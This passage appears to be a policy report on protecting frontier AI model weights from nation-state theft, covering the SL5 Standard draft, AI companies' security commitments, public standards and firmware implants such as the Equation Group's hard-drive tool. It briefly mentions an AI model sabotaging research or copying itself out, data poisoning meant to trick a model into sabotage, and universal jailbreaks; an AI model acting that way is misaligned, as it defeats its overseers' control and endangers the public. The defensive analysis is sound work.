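How well the cap works depends on its size, which the draft leaves each company to set according to its model's size and the threats it expects. Under RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month, a thief who used the whole allowance unnoticed would need 20 months to steal a one-terabyte model, and OC5 attackers have several years. The model would probably be out of date by then, and legitimate traffic would compete for the same allowance, but a company still could not assume that RAND's figure would protect its model.

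The SL5 Standard suggests that companies keep the cap low by combining results before sending them out, or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If that stops being true, the company needs a different control.

The cap has one authorised exception. Data too large to send under it, including a full copy of the weights, may leave on encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards", which the draft does not define. Security therefore depends as much on the people who approve and carry those media as on the hardware limit.

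### Chips that do not trust their own servers

An accelerator, a specialised chip that trains and runs AI models, normally relies on the server around it. The Standard requires the chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls that server. The chip receives encrypted data, blocks the server's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the data and does the calculation. It restores access only after encrypting the result. Traffic between chips is also encrypted.

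The chip must refuse to run firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, or any other code that lacks a valid signature. It must also provide attestation, a cryptographic proof of what code it is running, which other machines can check before sending the chip anything sensitive.

Chips on the market do not meet these requirements. According to the SL5 Standard, memory isolation and code checking on Nvidia's Blackwell generation depend on a protected area in the server's main processor rather than on the accelerator. Vendors' threat models exclude physical attack, so their assurances do not cover an attacker who has physical possession of the chip. Existing products also do nothing to stop an attacker from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

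The draft SL5 Standard identifies two promising approaches to that last problem. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, in which the chip's own firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order, without relying on the server's processor. The second is to run only large, pre-checked blocks of calculation, which a company could do without the chipmaker's help but with more complicated software. Everything else requires the chipmaker's help early, because the features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will exist in time.

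### Two people in the room

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Even the 13-month interval is longer than RAND's six months for people with access to weights, although the Standard adds continuous monitoring. Two people must approve important operations on a covered model, and at least one must be a top-level custodian.

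Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. This could be hard to put into practice, because every place from which staff can reach the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone. A researcher who uses the network daily therefore needs either the highest level or a permanent escort. A company with hundreds of such researchers would have to approve many of them for the highest level, which would weaken the reason for having that level. Some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights.

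Thiergart has said that the Task Force did not simply adopt government clearances because they take too long for the AI industry, many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and dividing information as strictly as secret programmes do would slow research too much.

### Which requirements a tester could check

Some controls are precise enough to give an inspector a number or a clear yes-or-no test, while others refer the company to a government document or let it choose.

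| Area | What an inspector could check | What the draft leaves to another document or to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Interlocking doors at every entrance; alarm response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on storage | Construction details, in ICD 705; the company picks the subset that applies |
| Emissions | 100 decibels of shielding around weight enclave racks | Protection of the wider Red Zone, partly in an NSA document from 1992 |
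| Links between sites | Two encryption devices from different suppliers, each certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher | Backup arrangements if a device fails |
| Output cap | A limit enforced by hardware | The size of the limit and how often to test it |
| Accelerators | Rejection of unsigned firmware, memory isolation and valid attestation, on a sample before acceptance | The type of tamper protection |
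| Other hardware | Very little | General supply chain guidance; a government standard for start-up checks |
| Staff | Two people present; screening every 13 to 18 months | Vetting details, in a separate Task Force document |

Hardware other than accelerators gets the least attention. The Standard has 14 controls on acquisition and supply chains, and ten of them mainly require the company to apply NIST SP 800-161, the government's general guidance on supply chain risk. The other four concern accelerators, apart from a passage on shielded racks. Few requirements are specific to servers, network cards or encryption devices. One control calls for X-ray inspection, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware, but only before first use and "periodically" afterwards. RAND gave weekly inspection as an example.

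### What the authors have not resolved

The SL5 Standard acknowledges three large uncertainties. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. The standard describes its five levels of vetting as the strongest feasible imitation of government clearances, and says that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws. An appendix adds that privacy law may restrict the monitoring of staff in Illinois and in California, where the industry is largely based.

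Hostile data is a harder problem. A model developer has to bring in text, code and images from outside, and any of it could contain material meant to corrupt a model or trick it into sabotage. The Standard requires a physically separate holding area where software screens everything before it goes further. But the Standard says that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that a real solution needs research breakthroughs. Its overview says that data stays in the holding area until it has passed both automated detection and human review, but the detailed control sends people only what the software has quarantined, or a sample of that. An attack that fools the software could therefore enter without anyone looking at it.

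They also doubt that long-distance links can be secured against nation-states, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. To protect weights, they require physical media for large transfers. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, or limit the exchange between sites to something like a daily delivery of disks. But the SL5 Network still uses long-distance links for other traffic, which may include research secrets that the draft also sets out to protect. Any such secrets would be exposed if the links can't be secured.

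The appendix leaves open smaller questions that affect the basic design. It does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether racks need the full 100 decibels. It also does not settle how much assurance a building offers when the company's own security chief certifies it, which the draft allows, although government rooms of this kind need government accreditation.

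### What changed from RAND's benchmark

The Standard is much more specific about chips and network layout than the benchmark by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND. It replaces one isolated network with enclaves inside a larger network, which gives researchers more freedom while keeping the weights in a smaller space. It also considers that an AI model might act as an insider by sabotaging research or copying itself out, but it postpones defences specific to that threat.

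The draft has no counterpart to several of RAND's strictest requirements: the eight independent layers of security, the mathematical proofs for critical hardware, the armed guards and the protection of executives. Later versions may add some of these, since version 0.1 is deliberately partial and focuses on measures with long lead times, and a company can hire guards fairly quickly. That explains the absence of the proofs and the layers less well. Proving a chip's design correct takes years, and a company has to decide on eight separate layers before it builds anything, so both seem to fit the draft's focus.

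### Since June 2026

The Task Force updated the draft on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number at 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). The Task Force's *Open Questions* page lists the same three main uncertainties as the March text. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the group is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies.

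Published commentary has focused more on who should pay attention to the problem than on the draft's individual controls. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

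Two estimates put the typical frontier developer well short of SL5, with two or three years left. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. In December 2026 *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal 2026), in the Financial Times, reported security reviews that put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes the reviews and says that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. The two estimates used different methods, so they are weak evidence of how fast the companies are improving.

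## Which attackers AI companies and public standards commit to stopping

RAND and the SL5 Task Force can describe an OC5 attacker but have no power to make anyone stop one. A company that holds model weights is committed to stopping such an attacker only if it has promised to, or if a law or standard requires it. Companies make these promises mainly in their published safety policies. A policy can mention a powerful attacker without committing the company to stop it, so the exact wording matters.

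### What Anthropic promises

In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the ASL-3 Security Standard (AI Safety Level 3, a grade the company defined for itself) required a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". That requirement does not cover attacks by intelligence services.

The same revision excluded more types of insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most skilled employees working under a state's control. From May 2025 it excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders not working under a state's control.

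Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since 8 July, gives the reasons in its changelog. One danger behind ASL-3 was that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out. The other danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft. The argument is reasonable for those two dangers, but it doesn't address a state that wants a single copy for its own use, which is the case that matters for a Five Eyes-grade attacker.

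Anthropic still treats ASL-3 as the minimum for its current models. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is a modest standard. Most attackers are not intelligence officers, so a developer could stop nearly all of them and still lose its model to one of the few agencies capable of an OC5 operation.

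### SL4, but only as a recommendation

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The company then split its policy into its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

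RAND's scale appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It sets no higher RAND level.

For automated research, the recommended level, RAND's SL4, doesn't quite match the recommended goal. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make anyone, "including those backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 is designed for standard operations by leading states, and a top-tier state that badly wanted a model would mount a top-priority operation, which calls for SL5. Anthropic partly addresses this gap by saying that security should match the strongest plausible attacker, so the level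 could rise. It also makes an exception for attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, who would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

In May 2026, Anthropic also changed the weapons threshold at which it recommends SL4. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for rare expertise. According to the article, Anthropic believes its models may give such groups significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic described the change as a way to track the threat more closely. That may be right, but the change also delays when Anthropic would recommend SL4.

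One provision comes closer to a binding promise. It applies if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a model that can automate AI research, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This amounts to a conditional commitment to something like SL4, but the condition may never hold because frontier companies are rarely far apart.

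### Research on stronger attackers

Anthropic has plans concerning the strongest attackers, but it commits only to research. Its policy provides for "moonshot" projects to explore unprecedented security against "the world's best-resourced attackers". In the May 2026 version of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it might become a target of such attackers "at some point in the future". RAND's tiers give little support for delaying protection against them, because an OC5 operation can take several years and could start well before its target model exists.

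By October the company had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security and explored which slow-to-change systems it would need to alter before working behind an air gap. It mostly measured how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and did not focus on equally strict physical security. It has since listed the controls it needs and started implementing them. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

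A second project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This would help detect tampering but wouldn't stop anyone from copying the weights.

Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, at which point its SL4 recommendation would apply. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security upgrades by 1 July 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by the time such AI arrives, but these upgrades could easily come after that.

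### OpenAI and the industry's shared position

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safety and security controls during development for models that have reached "Critical" capability, or that the company forecasts will reach it, whether or not it releases them. The clause doesn't specify an attacker or a RAND level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes the clause as a rare case of a developer accepting that unreleased models may need stronger protection than released ones. The essay also describes the details of the extra security as vague or missing, and criticizes frontier companies for a general lack of specificity.

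Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks of their own, so Anthropic's wording can't stand for the whole industry.

Google, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that new AI capabilities do "not demand novel security practices". *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) recommended established methods such as layered defences, penetration testing and access controls, updated where necessary. These methods would help against most attackers but fall well short of RAND's SL5. However, Meserole was speaking about AI and cybersecurity in general and set no level for protecting weights.

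| Date | Company text | Strongest attacker it mentions | Exclusions and limits | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, security standard | "Non-state attackers" | Sophisticated insiders; insiders working for a state | ASL-3, the company's own grade |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, recommendations for the industry | Users "backed by top-tier states" | Attackers bound by a credible safety regime; no promise to act alone | Roughly RAND SL4 |
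| July 2026 | Anthropic, own plan | "The world's best-resourced attackers" | Research projects only | No RAND level |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, roadmap | "Most attackers" | No assured effectiveness | ASL-3 |
| Quoted in 2026 | OpenAI, clause on models in development | None | Applies only at or near "Critical" capability | No RAND level |

### Public standards set no top-tier attacker

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code for developers whose models fall under the EU's AI Act. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, is a sample policy based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. For AI that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, it proposes RAND's SL3, with the goal of stopping theft by "most malicious attackers". METR notes that the code does not prescribe the sample policy's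 risk tiers or the protections attached to them, and that developers may choose others. METR also warns that its suggested protections may not be enough.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responded in 2026 with a draft, SP 800-239, and took comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as voluntary for private companies, though NIST's guidance often ends up in government contracts. The draft recommends confidential computing and human approval for critical operations. It covers threats including insiders, tampered firmware, compromised suppliers and interception of traffic between data centres. Amateurs and intelligence services can both attempt several of these kinds of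 attack, and Wiley mentions no attacker tier that a data centre should be able to withstand.

The draft is also limited in scope, because NIST has left the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. In RAND's scores, much of the gap between OC4 and OC5 comes from breaking into buildings and placing people inside the target, so a data centre could follow the whole draft and still have done little about either.

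In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes a US law and describes model weights as high-value targets "including for sophisticated state actors". The law would require large developers to run a security programme that is robust to outsiders and insiders and "scaled to the consequences of compromise". That could mean SL5 for the most dangerous models, but the proposal wouldn't require a regulator to read it that way. Developers would have to report a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, but the best intelligence services try to avoid detection.

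| Date | Public text or proposal | Attacker | RAND level | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | METR's example based on the EU code | "Most malicious attackers", for one cyber risk tier | SL3, chosen by METR | Template; the code does not prescribe the level |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's proposal for US law | "Sophisticated state actors" named as a threat | None | Proposal |
| 2026 | Draft NIST SP 800-239, as Wiley summarises it | Types of threat, without a stated strength | None | Voluntary draft |

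In the policy memo *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino urge the White House to speed up standards for high-security data centres and launch a small pilot for running models securely. They also want the NSA to extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers, to help the developers detect threats. Like RAND's supplier rules, this arrangement depends on developers trusting their own government's agencies.

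### What existing data centre standards leave out

Most companies build on general security standards, which were not written for AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) examined some of the most widely used, including NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. It applied them to a data centre with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models, and counted capable nation-states among the likely attackers.

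Ordinary security standards fit training clusters worst in how they monitor for intruders. They concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the building, but huge amounts of data move between machines inside a training cluster, and security teams have nowhere to inspect the traffic between accelerators. Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up. Even when they find something, a company has a reason to hesitate before stopping a training run to investigate, because the pause wastes expensive computing time.

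The foundation also found too little protection for checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training so they can recover from a crash. A thief who reached the backup storage might be able to steal the weights without touching the live system.

Two other gaps bear directly on Five Eyes-grade attackers:

- **Management systems and firmware.** Servers contain small controllers that let staff restart and update them remotely. An attacker who takes over the management network could spread across a whole cluster. Specialised chips and network cards add more firmware to trust, and there are so few suppliers that buyers have little bargaining power.
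- **Emissions and physical security.** Commercial standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking electromagnetic signals, except in classified settings.

The foundation suggested adding an AI overlay to SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems, which is close to what the SL5 Task Force published the following month. The Task Force's draft covers emissions in detail but has few specific requirements for servers and network cards. Even the most ambitious standard therefore leaves the problem with management systems largely unsolved.

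### Where the companies are thought to stand

Most outside estimates, including Thiergart's and the disputed security reviews that the Financial Times reported, put the leading developers at or near SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older assessment, put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3 and estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise describes the companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, but doesn't set out an assessment to support this. It cites some evidence that a single number can mislead. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how fast data can leave, but enforces the limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. A company can evidently have parts of SL4 in place while falling short of SL3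 elsewhere.

Rosen and Covino do not assign a security level, but they consider most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can likely stop cybercrime syndicates, so if Rosen and Covino are right, many companies have not fully reached SL3.

None of this is very strong evidence, because the people who make these estimates work in a small field and probably influence one another, and the companies keep most details of their security secret. But the people quoted here disagree about whether developers have reached SL3 or are just short of it, and none of them puts any developer near SL5.

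### Two lapses in 2026

In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, a model whose cyber capabilities Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release. They used a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched a limited release to selected partners. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses at the company. In March, Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

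Neither case was reported to be a state attack or to involve the theft of weights, and being able to use a model is very different from being able to copy it. The contractor case still shows how far ordinary commercial practice is from SL5. The SL5 Standard keeps its protected network cut off from the outside, so a company following it could not have given a contractor this kind of remote access. Anthropic wanted outside partners to use the model, and each partner added people and accounts that Anthropic didn't fully control. The source code leak happened without an attacker. A company that still makes such mistakes has a lot of basic work to do before an OC5 operation becomes its main problem.

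### Whether anyone has committed to OC5

Anthropic has not committed to withstanding a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service. The nearest it comes is its research on the best-resourced attackers and its conditional promise of something like SL4. The OpenAI clause doesn't specify an attacker. The public texts set no security level, except for METR's example, which suggests SL3.

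A firm promise from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would be surprising, because it would commit that company to security two levels above where most estimates place the industry. It would also be hard to keep, because it would depend on chips and buildings that developers mostly don't have today.

Companies may have stricter goals that they don't publish. Anthropic removes parts of its roadmap from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, and shows the full text to its full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. An internal goal of stopping OC5 would be worth having, but outsiders couldn't hold the company to it.

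## Implants hidden in firmware

Security teams usually respond to an intruder on a computer by erasing the disk and installing a clean operating system, but an implant in the firmware survives this. US agencies had such implants more than a decade ago, and RAND's security levels and the SL5 Standard both include measures that should stop them.

### What the leaks and infected machines revealed

The NSA catalogue of 2008 and 2009 offered implants for several parts of a computer. Appelbaum and colleagues reported that the developers favoured the BIOS, the program on the motherboard that runs before the operating system. WILL gives the code name of one motherboard product, IRONCHEF, and lists Cisco, Dell, Juniper, Hewlett-Packard and Huawei among the makers whose equipment the catalogue covered. The targets included professional routers and firewalls used by internet and mobile phone operators.

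According to Der Spiegel's account, reprinted by Boing Boing (2013), an implant could keep working after the owner had wiped the disk and installed a new operating system, and could load fresh spyware onto a computer that seemed clean. The developers called this "Persistence". Another product altered the firmware of hard drives made by Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung. The catalogue also listed systems that the developers planned to cover in a future release, so its list of brands was probably soon out of date.

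In February 2015, Kaspersky confirmed the hard-drive capability when it announced that it had recovered two Equation Group modules that could reprogram drive firmware (Kaspersky, 2015). It knew of no earlier malware that could do this. The modules worked on more than a dozen brands, compared with the four that Der Spiegel had named. The altered firmware survived formatting and gave the attackers a hidden storage area on the drive.

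Kaspersky knew of more than 500 victims of the group, but it described the module as extremely rare and thought the group had probably used it only a few times. The group may have used it more often, since owners have almost no way to detect altered drive firmware. The module would also be rare if an agency saved it for its most valuable targets, which would include the weights of a leading AI model.

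The capability stayed hidden for years, though perhaps not for the 15 years claimed in the title of *Malware infecting hard disk firmware remained hidden for 15 years* (Woodward, 2015). That figure fits the age of the Equation Group's operations better than that of the hard-drive modules, which nobody has shown to be so old. If the catalogue's hard-drive product was an early version of the same tool, about six years passed between the catalogue and Kaspersky's discovery. RAND expects an OC5 operation to take several years, so one could plausibly be completed in that time.

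Building the tool also required the drive makers' own source code, which ordinary hackers don't have. Costin Raiu, a Kaspersky researcher, said that nobody could have written the tool from public information, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* The developers may have stolen the code, or the drive makers may have handed it over for another purpose.

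The CIA worked on firmware too. In March 2017 WikiLeaks published "Dark Matter", a set of Vault 7 documents on tools that could persist in the firmware of Apple's Mac computers after the operating system was reinstalled. Apple said, after a preliminary assessment, that it had already fixed the Mac flaws in every model launched after 2013. Another Vault 7 release, in June 2017, described altered firmware for wireless routers from several manufacturers. The files show what the CIA had developed but contain little about how often it used the tools.

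### Why software checks can give the wrong answer

A program that inspects a disk reads it through the drive's firmware. If an attacker controls the firmware, it may return false data, and a better inspection program would receive the same false data. Checking the firmware doesn't help much either, because on the drives Kaspersky studied, both the check and the repair relied on the firmware itself. Kaspersky advised throwing a suspect drive away and buying a new one.

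That advice is easy to follow for one office computer. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. Each server has firmware in its main processor, drives, network cards and remote management controller. A company that suspected an implant somewhere in such a cluster could hardly replace all the hardware.

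The danger to model weights depends on where the implant is. An implant in a drive that holds only encrypted weights gives a thief little without the key. One in a management controller may give the attacker control of the server. An implant in an accelerator is the most serious, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that anyone who can modify an accelerator's firmware can switch off its memory isolation, its attestation and its encrypted data paths.

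A firmware implant also has to get the weights past the output cap. RAND suggests enforcing the cap with limited-bandwidth cables, and a simple cable has no firmware to alter. However, the cap doesn't remove the implant or stop sabotage.

The frameworks propose four main ways to keep hostile code out of the hardware or detect it. These methods differ widely in how much they rely on the manufacturer.

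| Defence | What the maker must do | Signing keys | Access to proprietary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a known-good copy (SL3) | Ship devices whose firmware reports stored files truthfully | Play no part in the comparison | None needed |
| Source-code audit (SL4) | Show all its code and ship exactly what it showed | Must sign only the audited version | Complete |
| Formal verification (SL5) | Manufacture exactly the design that was proved | Outside the proof, unless the proof also covers how the maker guards them | Complete design and specification |
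| Root of trust, attestation and signed code (SL5 Standard) | Build in the right keys and no back door | Must stay out of the attacker's reach | None to run the check, but needed to judge whether approved firmware is safe |

### Comparison with a known-good copy

At SL3, RAND asks a company to keep a "gold image", a protected, read-only copy of all the software that matters to the security of the weights. The company computes a cryptographic fingerprint of this copy and frequently checks the software in use against that fingerprint. A mismatch may reveal a break-in, or an innocent mistake worth correcting before someone exploits it.

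Comparing a system with a gold image works against intruders who change ordinary files, but not against the Equation Group's hard-drive tool, because the comparison relies on firmware that the attacker controls. RAND's rules on updates already cover firmware, which it places on the boundary between hardware and software. A company could extend the gold image to firmware too, but the check would still depend on the device reporting its own contents accurately.

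RAND reasonably includes the gold image at SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders. SL4 and SL5 also include it, but it should offer little protection against firmware implants from the stronger attackers those levels are meant to stop.

### Source-code audit

The SL4 audit covers the code behind the hardware, which is the right place to look for firmware implants. An auditor who reads a network card's firmware may find a back door or, more likely, an accidental flaw that would let an attacker install one.

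The first difficulty is getting access to hardware designs and firmware source code. IAPS found that independent researchers struggle to study AI hardware because its designs are proprietary. The Equation Group evidently had the drive makers' source code, which most of the manufacturers' customers have never seen. AI developers have little bargaining power to demand the same access.

RAND's examples of supply chain attacks include firmware vulnerabilities affecting millions of data centre servers, which came to light through a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte. RAND also cites a flaw in a remote management feature of Intel chips that went unfixed for seven years. Neither was necessarily deliberate, but an intelligence service could use an accidental flaw in place of a planted back door if it found the flaw before others did.

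The company must also know that the code it audited is the code on the device. A maker could show auditors a clean version and ship another, or an intruder at the maker could switch the code without the maker's knowledge. The company would need to rebuild the firmware from the audited source and confirm that the result matches what each device runs, a step that RAND's short description of the audit doesn't mention. The company would also have to repeat the work for every update, and RAND wants production systems to install critical security updates within seven days at SL3 and above.

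An audit can also help an attacker slightly, because every auditor with a copy of the source code is another place to steal it from. The Equation Group showed how useful such code can be.

Auditing source code can protect against hidden implants if the makers disclose all their firmware and the company can match it to what each device runs. RAND described network cards and graphics processors as a particularly large gap, which suggests that this condition was far from met in 2024. IAPS describes the designs as proprietary and gives no sign that the makers have since opened their code to outsiders.

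### Formal verification

A correct mathematical proof rules out every violation of the stated property, including those an auditor might overlook. If engineers proved that a chip never runs unsigned firmware, an attacker would gain nothing by searching the design for a bug that allowed it. That would remove some of an intelligence service's advantage in finding zero-days.

A proof covers only the stated property and the analysed design. It may not cover whether a chip leaks secrets through its power use, for example. It also can't show that the factory built the chip as designed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a back door that bypasses all its other protections. The draft asks chipmakers to use anti-tamper technology throughout design and production, but leaves them to enforce this themselves.

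RAND is sensible to limit the proofs to critical hardware, because a small component at the boundary of a protected system is much easier to specify than a whole accelerator. This approach works best if the company keeps the critical hardware simple. SL4 already encourages this by requiring outside connections to pass through specialised hardware with few features.

More work of this kind has some support in the field. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification ninth among the most important priorities. The definition used covers provable limits on what AI systems can do as well as on hardware, so the ranking isn't a specific endorsement of proofs for chips.

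Formal verification therefore also holds only if the manufactured chip matches the verified design and the proof covers the property the attacker would try to break.

### Root of trust, signed code and attestation

The SL5 Standard deals most directly with false answers from compromised firmware. It starts the check in the accelerator's hardware, beneath the firmware, and lets another machine verify the result.

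1. During manufacturing, the maker puts a secret identity key into the chip, along with a way to recognise the maker's signature. These form the hardware root of trust, the part that everything else relies on.
2. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks that the firmware carries a valid signature. The chip rejects any that doesn't, even if the attacker has full control of the server.
3. The chip records measurements of the firmware it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key.
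4. Another machine examines this attestation before it sends the chip any sensitive data. Accelerators must also authenticate one another, without relying on the servers around them.

Signing and measuring firmware is a large improvement on the hard drives of 2015. An implant that rewrote the firmware would break the signature, and if it ran anyway, it should produce a different measurement. Even if the server's own drive or start-up code were compromised, it could not forge the measurement the chip reports.

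Attestation proves which firmware is running but does not show whether that firmware is safe. If the maker signs a flawed version, the chip will correctly attest to it. The chip will also attest to hostile firmware that someone signed with a stolen key or with the maker's help.

RAND lists access to code- and firmware-signing keys as an attack vector, citing Windows, Intel and Cisco infrastructure as examples, and thinks only very well-resourced attackers are likely to manage it. It notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys. Those cases mostly concern ordinary software, but they show that a large, experienced company can lose control of the keys its customers rely on to verify its code.

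A chip could pass all of the draft's acceptance tests even if its maker had lost its signing key or built in a back door. Testing only a sample could also miss a single altered chip, including one changed during shipment.

A developer could depend less on the maker by accepting only firmware that independent auditors have examined, and by comparing its firmware measurements with those of other customers. The comparison would reveal a version made for one target. The draft requires continuous checking of attestations and tamper-resistant records of them, which would help, but it doesn't require an audit of the accelerator's firmware or a comparison between customers.

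These controls work only if the attacker cannot use the maker's signing key, alter the chip in the factory or exploit a flaw in the root of trust. They could be very effective against a foreign intelligence service that can do none of these things. But an agency that has already obtained hard-drive makers' source code might well be able to do at least one of them if it cared enough about the target.

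### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing uses a root of trust and attestation to protect the weights in a protected area of the hardware while a model is running. At SL4, RAND wants this area to generate and keep the key to the weights, and to run only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers but never the weights or the key. Done properly, this would make an implant elsewhere in the server much less useful.

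Experts still consider this work unfinished and a priority. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing for important AI components fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

The main weakness of confidential computing in current products, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is that it also depends on the server's main processor. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors that required physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers obtained secret keys, including ones used for attestation, and showed that an attacker could make Nvidia's confidential computing appear to be on when it was off.

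The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is a poor fit for defending against OC5, though it may be reasonable for a cloud customer worried about remote hackers. RAND expects OC5 attackers to place people inside a company and to evade an ordinary target's physical access controls more than 80 per cent of the time. SL5's guards, inspections and two-person rule would make such an attack harder, but the security of the weights would then depend on the building's protections as much as on the chip's.

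Accelerators have also had flaws that attackers could exploit without physical access. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw published in January 2024 that let a hostile program read data left in a graphics processor's memory, possibly including model weights. Such flaws can be fixed, but they show that a company shouldn't assume memory isolation is reliable just because a chip has it.

Current confidential computing products are designed against a weaker adversary. In the SL5 Standard's version, accelerators resist tampering and protect themselves from the server. That version would remain secure under the same condition as the root of trust.

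### Have servers already solved the problem?

The catalogue dates from 2008 and 2009, and manufacturers have responded since. Many servers now verify their start-up code and accept only signed firmware. RAND considers modern devices with a root of trust ordinary enough to include at SL1. An old BIOS implant would probably fail on a new server, and Apple's fixes suggest that some of the CIA's tools had stopped working before WikiLeaks published them.

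The objection is correct about the old tools. Signed firmware has also made new ones harder to build, because an attacker needs a flaw in the verification, a signing key or help from someone who has one. These requirements are serious obstacles for criminals, but an intelligence service that can work on one target for years could plausibly meet them.

Recent evidence suggests that firmware flaws remain fairly common. In January 2024 researchers disclosed PixieFail, a set of flaws in widely shared start-up code. RAND notes that the flaws became public before all the affected vendors had issued fixes, because each vendor had to produce its own. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's widely used management-controller software to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. In September 2025 the security company Binarly reported that altered firmware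 could pass the signature checks on some Supermicro management controllers. The Supermicro case counts most against the objection, because those servers had the protection meant to stop such firmware.

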